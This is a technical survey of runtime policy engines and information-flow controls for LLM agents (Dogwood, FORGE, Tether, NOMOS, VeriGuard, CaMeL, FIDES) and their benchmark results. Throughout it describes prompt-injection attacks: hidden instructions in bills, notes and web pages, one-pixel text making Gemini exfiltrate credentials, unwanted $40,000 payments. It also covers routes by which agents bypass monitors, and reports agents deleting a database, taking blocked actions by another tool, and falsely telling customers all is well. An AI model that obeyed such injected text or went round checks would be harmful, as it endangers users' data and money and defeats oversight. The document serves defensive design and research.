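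The automaton is crude, since it stops an agent that has read a customer file from even looking up a postcode online, though the request might reveal nothing. A more exact rule would refuse only requests that pass on customer information, but Schneider's result shows that a monitor cannot enforce exactly that rule. Suppose an agent reads a customer's file and then sends the word "yes" to an outside address. The word reveals something about the file if the agent would have sent "no" had the file been different, but a monitor can observe only the run that took place. Monitors that prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless requests.

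Schneider's results also explain why operators can combine prohibitions. Removing runs from the permitted set never breaks a safety property, so an operator who adds a second monitor gets the protection of both. An engine that refuses every action therefore satisfies almost any safety property, so satisfying one does not ensure that the agent will be useful.

### Why a monitor cannot guarantee that the task gets done

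"The customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the customer has waited, the agent might still answer in the next step, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent would only make an answer less likely.

Setting a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. "No customer waits more than 24 hours" is a safety property because the failure is final after 24 hours. However, Schneider notes that a monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. When the deadline passes, the monitor can detect the failure and alert someone, but halting the agent doesn't answer the customer.

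Brooker draws the same distinction between safety and liveness, which for him includes an agent's success rate and cost. Careful prompting and good context management improve liveness, but he considers them insufficient for safety. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood about what must eventually happen. An engine can check such rules and report on them, but it can't enforce them just by refusing actions.

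Five years after Schneider's paper, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. They require a monitor to be sound, so that it never lets through a run that breaks the rule, and transparent, so that it leaves the meaning of permitted runs unchanged.

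A policy might require every refund to have an entry in the company's accounts. An agent that issues a refund and then writes the entry obeys this rule in the end, but the rule is broken between the two steps. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either allow the refund and risk the agent stopping before it writes the entry, or block the refund and also stop agents that would have written the entry. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent tries to write the entry and then release both actions, or it can allow the refund and write the entry itself.

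Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither. The result applies only to reasonable properties, such as those a computer can check.

For agents, these extra powers are limited. Holding back a tool call works only if the agent can continue without its result, and an agent often needs the result to choose its next step. Inserting an action works when the missing action is obvious, like a ledger entry with a known amount, but no monitor can insert a correct diagnosis of a software fault or a well-judged reply to a complaint. If an edit automaton holds back a refund until the agent tries to write the ledger entry, and the agent never does, the accounts stay consistent but the customer never gets the refund.

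### What the rules of current engines can express

Current designs differ mainly in which earlier events can affect a verdict. The simplest keep no history and only check the proposed tool call against access rules. Sistla and colleagues place Cedar and two research systems, AgentSpec and Progent, in this group. These systems can stop an agent from issuing a refund above $500 or calling a forbidden tool, but they cannot stop it from reading a file and then sending an email if each action is allowed on its own.

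Strands Box, a free sandbox from AWS, adds a history that covers several kinds of action. It encloses the agent with Seatbelt, the macOS process limits described earlier, and sends its actions through separate checkpoints for shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network traffic. Each checkpoint gets its verdict from a Dogwood engine and writes to the same history. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* gives an example that closely matches the automaton above. After an agent reads a file from a customer-data folder, a rule can block its outbound web requests, whether a shell command or a Python script read the file. If each tool had a separate history, the network checkpoint would have no record that Python had opened the file.

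The shared history also supports rules about order and quantity. An operator can let an agent upload code only after the tests pass, or cap a payments service at $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent that investigates faults may post to Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth post fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying to diagnose the failure.

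A single history records the order of events but not which events influenced which. Suppose one agent reads a confidential contract, and a minute later an unrelated agent sends a public newsletter. If the two agents share a history, a rule against sending after reading would block the newsletter. FORGE instead keeps a graph in which each event points to the later events that may depend on it. No path leads from the contract to the newsletter, so FORGE would allow it. If the first agent had sent the second a message about the contract, and the second had read that message before writing the newsletter, a path would exist and the same rule would block the newsletter.

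FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a database language that lets a rule refer to itself. If an email depends on a message, the message on a summary and the summary on a file, one short rule can trace the email back to the file, however many agents are involved. A rule can also require that a protected action trace back to an approval. Palumbo and colleagues treat each of a model's messages as depending on everything earlier in the conversation. This avoids missing an influence, but in a long session almost everything is soon treated as depending on almost everything else, so FORGE loses much of its advantage over a simple history.

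Tether records the state of files as well as events. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, and Tether allows it. The second overwrites the report with a confidential list of servers. Tether allows this too, but marks the report as sensitive. The third command is identical to the first, but Tether refuses it because the report now contains the confidential list. An engine that judged commands by their text would treat both uploads the same way.

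Tether can also prove statements about an entire policy. For its test policy, Lean has confirmed that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, sends secret data to an outside host. Tether reports that Dogwood can trace data only through a fixed number of copies, because its history does not attach lasting marks to files. An operator can avoid this weakness with the blunter rule that forbids all outbound requests after the first read, since the number of copies then makes no difference.

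| Design | What can affect a verdict | A rule it can enforce | What its rules cannot follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Progent, Cedar | The proposed call | No refund of $500 or more | Anything that depends on earlier calls |
| Strands Box with Dogwood | One history of shell, Python, tool and network actions | At most $100 a day in payments | Data copied more than a fixed number of times |
| FORGE | A graph of which events may have influenced others, across agents | No protected action without an approval behind it | Influences that its added code does not record |
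| Tether | The state of files and of the agent's context | No upload of a file that now contains secrets | Counts and rates; activity inside databases |

An operator has to choose among these designs based on the harm to be prevented, because they cannot be ranked from weak to strong. Tether can follow a secret through any number of copies, but in its current form it cannot count refunds, which Dogwood does easily. A plain Cedar rule is enough to limit a single payment, and it still supports the automated analysis that Dogwood's rules about history do not.

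### Second routes to the same effect

A policy engine can refuse only the actions that pass through it, so an agent may carry out a blocked action by another route, as Microsoft's agent did. Rules that identify actions by tool name are especially vulnerable. A rule against the "delete customer" tool won't stop an agent from deleting a customer through another tool that sends commands directly to the database.

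Strands Box applies Brooker's idea of a single exit by using the sandbox to make the policy layer "the only way out of the box". But the operator can accidentally open another route by granting the agent direct access to a file. The operating system then controls that access, and the policy engine neither checks nor records reads of the file. If the file contains customer records, the rule that blocks web requests after such a read would not apply. To prevent this, the operator has to leave the file off the direct-access list and let the agent reach it only through the checkpoints.

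Long chains of services create similar gaps. AWS's hosted engine links the actions in a session through an identity token sent with each request. If a request passes through a company's own equipment, AWS says that equipment must forward the token. The rules about history also do not control requests between a gateway and a target in a different AWS account or region.

When a policy engine refuses an action without halting the agent, other ways to reach the same result matter more. In Schneider's model, the run ends at the first forbidden step. Agents usually continue after a refusal, which lets them correct mistakes but also lets them try one route after another. An operator can limit this by ending the session after several refusals.

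### Commands that are hard to interpret

A policy engine can read the amount of a refund directly because the refund call has named fields, but a shell command has no such structure. The command `python cleanup.py` could delete temporary files or the whole project, depending on what the script contains when it runs, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier. Even a short command can contain variables that the shell fills in only when it runs the command. A rule that searches the command for forbidden words misses both the script's contents and the variables' values.

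Strands Box handles the problem by supplying its own interpreters for shell commands and Python, so the engine can inspect each operation as the interpreter reaches it. The disadvantage is that its shell does not run arbitrary Linux programs, so Sistla and colleagues could not test Strands Box on their coding tasks.

Tether runs the real command on a temporary copy of the files, records its requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This resembles how edit automata hold actions back, but Sistla and colleagues claim only that Tether enforces safety properties.

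Watching the operating system shows which files a program opened, but not how it used their contents. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data between them. An agent that searches every file on the computer for a word also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats it as having read secrets and blocks later actions. Databases are harder to monitor, because watching the operating system shows the connection but not which records the agent changed. Tether can block such connections entirely, but an agent that maintains a database could not then do its work.

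### More code to trust

Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Cedar check on a single refund comes close to meeting this requirement. The more capable designs all add software to the trusted computing base.

For Strands Box, the additional software includes two language interpreters and the components that intercept network traffic. Brooker told Help Net Security that this is a trade-off, because more code means more opportunities for bugs, and a bug here could let an agent get past the rules. AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with many generated inputs. An engine that uses past events to make decisions also depends on an accurate record of them. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's users must provide reliable timestamps, proof that events are genuine, durable storage, and strict separation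 between customers' records. Someone who could delete log entries could reset a spending limit without changing the rule.

Tether's proofs cover its rules but not the software that translates a program's behaviour into the actions used in those rules. Enforcement also depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the temporary file system and the network proxy working correctly. Early versions failed to track hard links, which give one file a second name, so an agent could bypass the rules even though the proofs were correct. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE, similarly, must intercept every relevant action and receive accurate facts.

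Some harmful actions would pass even if all this software worked perfectly. A coding agent with permission to edit a file can insert a security flaw into it, and the engine can't distinguish this from any other edit to an approved file. Sistla and colleagues suggest having a model classify such edits before the rules apply, but the engine's guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

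## Writing the rules, and what they achieve in tests

A policy engine enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn a phone company's written policy into rules. The policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded conversations that had ended well. Nothing in the engine would have revealed the mistake, because every refusal followed the rule.

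The quality of the rules limits how much protection they provide. Operators can write rules by hand, have a model compile them from a written policy, or have a model generate new ones for each task.

### Where the rules come from

An engineer who knows the policy can write each rule as a short piece of code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four such checks, called gates, for an airline's customer-service agent. One gate blocks the cancellation of a reservation unless its fare, booking time, insurance and unused flights make it eligible. The others check baggage charges, forbid changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it.

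Rules written by hand can still be wrong. When Reddy and colleagues compared the gates' refusals with the correct solution to each task, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Their software also fails open, meaning that it allows the action if a gate crashes.

Many organisations already have a written policy, which a model can translate into rules that cover every task. FORGE, described in the previous section, offers this option. Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. They do not guarantee that the translation is correct, so an omitted clause stays unenforced unless someone notices the omission.

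Rules written for a single task come closest to least privilege. In *Progent* (2025), a model reads the user's request and writes rules that allow only the tool calls the task needs. As the agent works, a model also rewrites the rules if it decides that a tool's result calls for new ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hidden instructions in a result could cause the model to loosen the rules. According to Yu and colleagues, a later version of Progent uses a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, to determine whether each update narrows or widens the agent's permissions.

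### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS starts with the written policy, a list of the agent's tools and their fields, and a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". A person prepares the vocabulary once for each type of work. This includes writing the code that tests each condition and recording which fields the condition reads and which tools can change it. The compiler then works in four steps:

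1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A model proposes rules for each clause. It can only say which tools to block and when, using conditions from the vocabulary. It does this five times, and NOMOS later keeps only the rules that win a majority vote.
3. Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the tool list and the vocabulary, and repairs or discards faulty ones.
4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

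The checks in the third step look for rules that cannot work. For example, a shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any of them. NOMOS detected the deadlock and removed those two tools from the rule, because the vocabulary lists them as the way to satisfy the condition.

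The airline's rules required the customer's confirmation even for eight tools that only look up or calculate information. NOMOS narrowed this requirement to the tools that change data. It also dropped rules that depended on a field the tool doesn't have, and rules that required authentication although the airline's agent had no tool for it.

NOMOS reduced 79 proposals for the airline to 10 rules, and 53 proposals for the shop to 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but 29 airline proposals and 7 shop proposals had structural faults. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so a stronger model does not remove the need for checking.

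The structural checks cannot establish that a rule matches the policy's meaning, and the backward rule about overdue bills passed all of them. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying recorded conversations of an unprotected agent. They flag a rule if it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a given tool in conversations that ended successfully. The replay can only reveal rules that refuse too much, and only for tools that appear in the recordings. The structural checks also examine each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still block each other permanently.

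While the agent is running, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so if the agent falsely claims that the user approved a transfer, the claim has no effect.

A rule can forbid an action while a condition holds or until one holds, and the two forms give different results when a fact is missing. A rule against changing basic economy tickets allows the change if the ticket type is unknown, while a rule that requires confirmation blocks the action if no confirmation is recorded. The compiler therefore prefers the second form for confirmations and authorisations.

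Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one test, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's retry. The agent could have asked the customer again, but it gave up and passed the conversation to a human. The rule prevents an agent from gradually changing an action the user has approved, but it also causes interruptions like this one.

Yu and colleagues, who work for the company that owns NOMOS, have published all the rules it enforced and the separate rules they used to count violations. Outsiders cannot rerun the system because the company has not released the software.

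### When a model supplies the facts

Ordinary code often cannot tell whether an email address came from the user or from a malicious document. Some systems ask a model for facts like this and then apply fixed rules to its answers.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe a system that fills in a fixed form before each action. Code supplies some of the answers, such as whether the task permits the tool or an approval is still outstanding. A model supplies others, such as where an argument came from, by choosing from a short list. Before anyone deploys the rules, a solver called Z3 searches for a combination of answers r and a verdict v that satisfies:

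the rules give v for r, **and** v breaks a safety requirement

If no such combination exists, the rules satisfy the requirement for every possible set of answers.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and verify program code. A model writes the policy as a Python function p, along with conditions C₁ that must hold before it runs and C₂ that must hold afterwards. A program verifier then tries to prove {C₁} p {C₂}, which means that if C₁ holds before p runs, C₂ holds after it finishes. At run time, another model call reads the agent's data and fills in the function's inputs.

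In both systems, the proof covers only the step from facts to verdict. Suppose a rule forbids emails to addresses outside the company, and the model reports that an outside address is internal. The verified code then allows the email to leave the company, even though the proof is still valid. An example in VeriGuard's instructions to the model shows how such an error could arise. A message gives an address for one recipient and only a name for another, but the sample answer lists addresses for both.

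A rule that depends only on facts supplied by code remains reliable even if the model gets a fact wrong. If ActGov has excluded the payment tool from a task, the model's mistake about where an account number came from cannot make the tool available. But a rule that depends on the mistaken fact may allow a forbidden action or refuse a permitted one. That makes the rule a probabilistic defence, and an attacker who writes text that the model reads may be able to increase its error rate. The model can still choose the wrong answer even when it must pick from a fixed list.

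On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, average attack success rates against four undefended models ranged from 50% to 64%. No attacks succeeded with VeriGuard, or when a model judged each action directly without any verified code. But VeriGuard let more legitimate work through. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.3% of tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% under the model judge. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added the formal proof, so this test cannot show how much protection the proof provides.

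VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions on Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules about what particular users may do on websites. About 9% of its refusals were wrong, even though its code had been verified.

The response to a violation also affects how much work gets done. When VeriGuard ended the task, agents completed no tasks in the attack tests. When it blocked only the offending tool call, they completed 44.6% of tasks. Blocking the call and telling the agent which rule it had broken raised this to 63.3%. Telling the agent without blocking the call produced a similar completion rate, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

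### How refusals can raise task success

Tests on τ²-bench show that a refusal can increase the amount of work an agent completes. The benchmark simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, with a model playing the customer. The agent receives tools and a written policy, and is scored mainly on whether it leaves the database in the correct state.

The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of their agent's failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. An agent may cancel an ineligible reservation and tell the customer that all is well. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the database stays correct and the agent can look for a permitted solution.

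Reddy and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model. Their four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. When they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate refused something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8% to 26%.

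Agents don't always recover after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed in all five runs. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stronger instructions in the prompt would have produced some of the same gains. They tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the effect on new tasks could be smaller. A single trial with the stronger GPT-5.2 showed a rise from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the uncertainty range ran from almost no gain to a gain of about 21 points.

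Three studies have measured task success on this benchmark with and without rules. They used different agents and settings, so the table supports comparisons within each row but not between rows.

| Study | Main agent model | Airline tasks completed | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% → 42.0% | 62.5% → 57.8% (eight tasks only) |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
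| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three leading models | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

All three studies found a clearer improvement for the airline than for the shop. The shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending, so a rule often duplicates an existing check. Most of the actions NOMOS blocked in the shop lacked the customer's confirmation. Acting without confirmation breaks the policy, but the database can still match the benchmark's expected final state.

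Results from selected tasks can exaggerate the benefit. Reddy and colleagues chose eight airline tasks because they had many policy violations. The gain on those tasks was 30 points, compared with 12.4 on the full set. Yu and colleagues cite a rise from 58% to 98% for FORGE on six selected tasks, far more than the average gains in the table.

### Violations, wrong refusals and delay

Yu and colleagues measured violations by replaying the agent's actions through a separate set of handwritten rules, since counting with the rules NOMOS enforced would have been circular. With NOMOS, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In the shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

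These figures apply if the customer has to confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% and the shop rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The policy's wording supports the stricter reading but doesn't rule out the other.

The airline agent also made far fewer changes under NOMOS, 116 instead of 353. But the share of conversations that completed the task without any violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, so the agent wasn't avoiding violations simply by doing nothing. The increase in overall task success is less certain, because it was statistically significant for solving the same task two, three or four times in a row but not for solving it once.

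Agents completed more airline tasks with the 10 compiled rules (47.6%) than with the 16 handwritten ones (42.8%). Fifty tasks are too few to show that compiling rules generally works as well as writing them by hand.

Two rule sets can agree because their authors misread the policy in the same way. In a replay of the unprotected airline conversations, NOMOS refused 228 changes, and the separate handwritten rules refused all of them too. However, both sets wrongly applied the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" to cabin upgrades, which another clause permits. A review of a sample found four such refusals.

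The checks themselves take almost no time. NOMOS needs about 3 microseconds per decision, and Palumbo and colleagues report a median of less than a millisecond for FORGE on τ²-bench. FORGE increased the median running time by less than 7% on τ²-bench and by about 20% in MALADE, a system in which several agents study drug safety. Part of the delay comes from the extra steps an agent takes after a refusal. In MALADE, agents restricted only by their instructions made 40 unauthorised requests for drug data over 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and the final answers were just as accurate.

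### Tests with prompt injection

AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with hidden instructions. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS and *Progent* on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same agent model and attacks, so these results are directly comparable.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
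|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with rules generated for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, with rules compiled from a policy | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay a bill stored in a file. Neither request named an account, so rules based on the request could not restrict the recipient. NOMOS had a general rule from the written policy that allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or dealt with before. This rule stopped the attacker's payment, but it also stopped the legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill.

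The comparison somewhat favours NOMOS. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after seeing that it blocked ordinary tasks. Progent's results also depend on the model that generates its rules, and this test used a fairly small one. Yu and colleagues note that in Progent's own evaluation, generated rules let 1.0% of attacks succeed and lowered task success by about 3 percentage points, while handwritten rules stopped every attack.

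NOMOS's rules reduced task completion by amounts that varied widely with the type of work. In tests without attacks, completion fell from 75.0% to 70.0% for travel, from 87.5% to 65.0% for office work, and from 90.5% to 14.3% for Slack. The Slack rules stopped every attack but also kept the agent from doing most of its job.

Palumbo and colleagues found a similar trade-off on AgentDojo. Adding FORGE's rules to an agent whose prompt already repeated the user's request reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The rules also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

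Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four agent models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks require agents to act on information they find along the way. GPT-5.5 used half of the test cases to propose the rules over ten rounds of revision, and people reviewed them. The rules were tested on the other half. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, ActGov reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. With Progent in the same test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 21.7% of tasks.

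ActGov's rules did not transfer well to unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues used the rules developed for AgentDojo on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of tasks. The 60.0% figure may also be optimistic for new work, because each test case combines a task with an attack, so the same task could appear in both halves of the data.

### Intent, context and the violations that rules missed

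A rule tests conditions that someone chose in advance, but the right decision may depend on what the user meant or on unusual circumstances. Critics can therefore object that rules cannot capture what makes an action right or wrong. The failures researchers have measured support this objection much more for some tasks than for others.

A more complete set of rules could have prevented nearly all the violations that NOMOS missed in customer service, using information that was already available. Few of them had to do with intent. Of the 40 in the shop, 26 broke clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, such as the restriction on where a refund may go. Another 13 occurred because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The rules should have blocked the remaining one, and Yu and colleagues do not explain why the live gate allowed it. All three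 airline violations concerned baggage charges.

A model can also break a rule because of misleading context. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Reddy and colleagues found that agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate checked the reservation in the database, so the customer's false information did not affect its decision.

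These counts include only violations of clauses that the measuring rules covered. A model that reviewed a sample of 160 changes against the full policies flagged 14 more under other clauses, such as whether insurance covered a customer's reason for cancelling. The model made many mistakes, so 14 isn't a reliable count. But clauses that require judgement are the hardest to encode, so the measured failures probably understate how often rules miss violations.

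Intent mattered more in the prompt injection tests. In 8 of 288 banking tests, the agent followed a hidden instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone the user had paid before. NOMOS allowed these payments because its rule treated any payment to a known recipient as one the user had requested. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent sent $40,000 in four payments to a known recipient after the user had only asked a question. A rule that linked each payment to a specific request might have stopped these payments, but Yu and colleagues have not tested one.

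Other attacks succeeded because the rule checked the wrong aspect of the action. In a travel task, a hidden instruction led the Llama agent to include the user's passport and credit card numbers in an email to an address the user had supplied. The recipient was legitimate, and the policy did not forbid sending private details to that address. Some attacks succeeded without a tool call when the agent recommended a particular hotel in its reply, which a gate on tool calls cannot prevent.

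The Slack results are the strongest evidence for the objection. If a user asks the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link the user never mentioned. A hidden instruction can also tell it to open such a link. A rule that tests only whether the user named the link has to allow both actions or refuse both. To distinguish them, the rule would need more information, such as who posted the link and whether the user had asked the agent to act on that person's messages.

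## Rules that follow untrusted data

The same tool call can be harmless or harmful depending on where its contents came from. Suppose an agent emails a contract to jo@example.com. That is harmless if the user typed the address, but if the agent took it from a stranger's document, the contract may be going to a thief. A policy engine that receives only the tool call cannot distinguish the two cases. NOMOS's Slack rules had the same problem with links.

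An operator can avoid the problem by never giving one agent the combination of access that makes such an email dangerous. If the agent needs all that access, ordinary code can label each piece of data with its origin and check the labels before every action, a method called information-flow control.

### Combinations of access that allow theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Almost any web request can send data out, including one that loads an image, because the web address can contain the stolen data.

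One tool can supply all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Willison also describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. An online guide contained instructions in text one pixel high. Gemini, the model behind the tool, followed the instructions, collecting credentials and code from the user's workspace and sending both to a malicious site through a browser.

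Removing any one of the capabilities breaks the attack. Willison gives this advice mainly to people who connect tools themselves, because toolmakers cannot fix a combination they did not choose. He doesn't accept filters as a substitute, since even one that catches 95% of attacks lets too many through.

The trifecta covers only theft. If an agent reads strangers' emails and can shut down servers, a hidden instruction could cause an outage without any data leaving the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes this kind of damage. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

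- A: It processes untrustworthy input.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a server. Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a user's inbox. The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running the assistant in a test environment with no real data. The designer can also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft.

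Willison advises users to avoid his combination entirely, but Meta permits all three properties if a person or some other reliable check supervises the agent. Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then permanently lose outside communication before opening internal systems. Because the web pages would still be in its context, it would also have to lose the ability to alter those systems.

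Neither rule prevents an agent's own mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have complied with the Rule of Two if it had read only trusted files, because the rule allows B and C together. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also permits an agent with only A and C to send spam.

Both rules apply to the agent's access as a whole. An email assistant that reads messages from anyone and replies to anyone has all three properties, even though most of its emails are harmless. To let it send the harmless ones without supervision, the operator needs a rule that applies to each email separately.

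### One email request under CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, without reading them, and specifies where ordinary code should send them.

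Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and built CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without reading the malicious text.

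CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = find_latest_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
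```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. When a tool returns a value, the interpreter attaches labels that record where the value came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the title. The interpreter gives these answers the labels of the notes, because they depend on the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the inputs against a policy. If the policy does not allow the call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

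Suppose the user, Bob and a supplier attended the meeting, and all three can edit the notes. Bob wants a price list that the user has shared only with him. The values then have these labels:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The shared notes | User, Bob, supplier |
| `address` | The shared notes | User, Bob, supplier |
| `title` | The shared notes | User, Bob, supplier |
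| `document` | The user's files, and the shared notes through `title` | User, Bob |

Suppose also that the policy allows an email to be sent only if the user already trusts the recipient and the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message. If the notes are accurate, Bob meets both conditions and the email goes out without the user having to approve it.

If a dishonest supplier adds an instruction to the notes telling the model to delete the user's files, it has no effect, because the program contains no deletion and the quarantined model has no tools. If the supplier replaces Bob's address with their own, the program still runs as written, but the policy stops the email because the supplier may not read the price list. Replacing the price list's title with that of a salary file also fails, because Bob may not read salaries. But if the supplier substitutes the title of last year's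 price list, which Bob may read, the email meets both conditions and Bob gets the wrong prices.

The plan alone blocks the deletion attempt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions are possible. Untrusted data can select a branch already in the program, but it cannot add one. The labels and the policy stop the changed address and the salary file, so a CaMeL system without policies would allow both.

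Because the privileged model does not read the notes, its provider never receives them. Willison points out that a user could run a smaller quarantined model on their own computer and keep private data there.

### How FIDES lets the plan change

CaMeL's privileged model must write its program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead keeps the usual agent loop, so the model can choose each tool call after the previous one returns. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unopened, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted.

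Each label in FIDES covers integrity, meaning who could have influenced the data, and confidentiality, meaning who may read it. When the agent combines values x and y into a new value z, the labels combine as follows:

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cal can read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee can read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If the same groups can write to the files, any of the four people could have influenced the summary. A simpler scheme labels data only as trusted or untrusted and treats any mixture as untrusted.

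A policy can then require that only trusted data influence a consequential action. Another can require that every recipient of a message be a permitted reader:

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

Costa and colleagues note that the rule about readers limits what a successful prompt injection can leak but does not prevent the injection. The integrity rule, used alone, allows a leak whenever the instruction came from a trusted source, on the assumption that the user intended it. That assumption would have been wrong in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the user had been deceived. A label restricting who could read the cloud credentials could still have stopped their transmission.

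FIDES can also limit how much information from untrusted text reaches the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The quarantined model reads the emails and stores its answer, which must be yes or no, in a variable. The main model reads this single bit and decides whether to continue. If it continues, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a second variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

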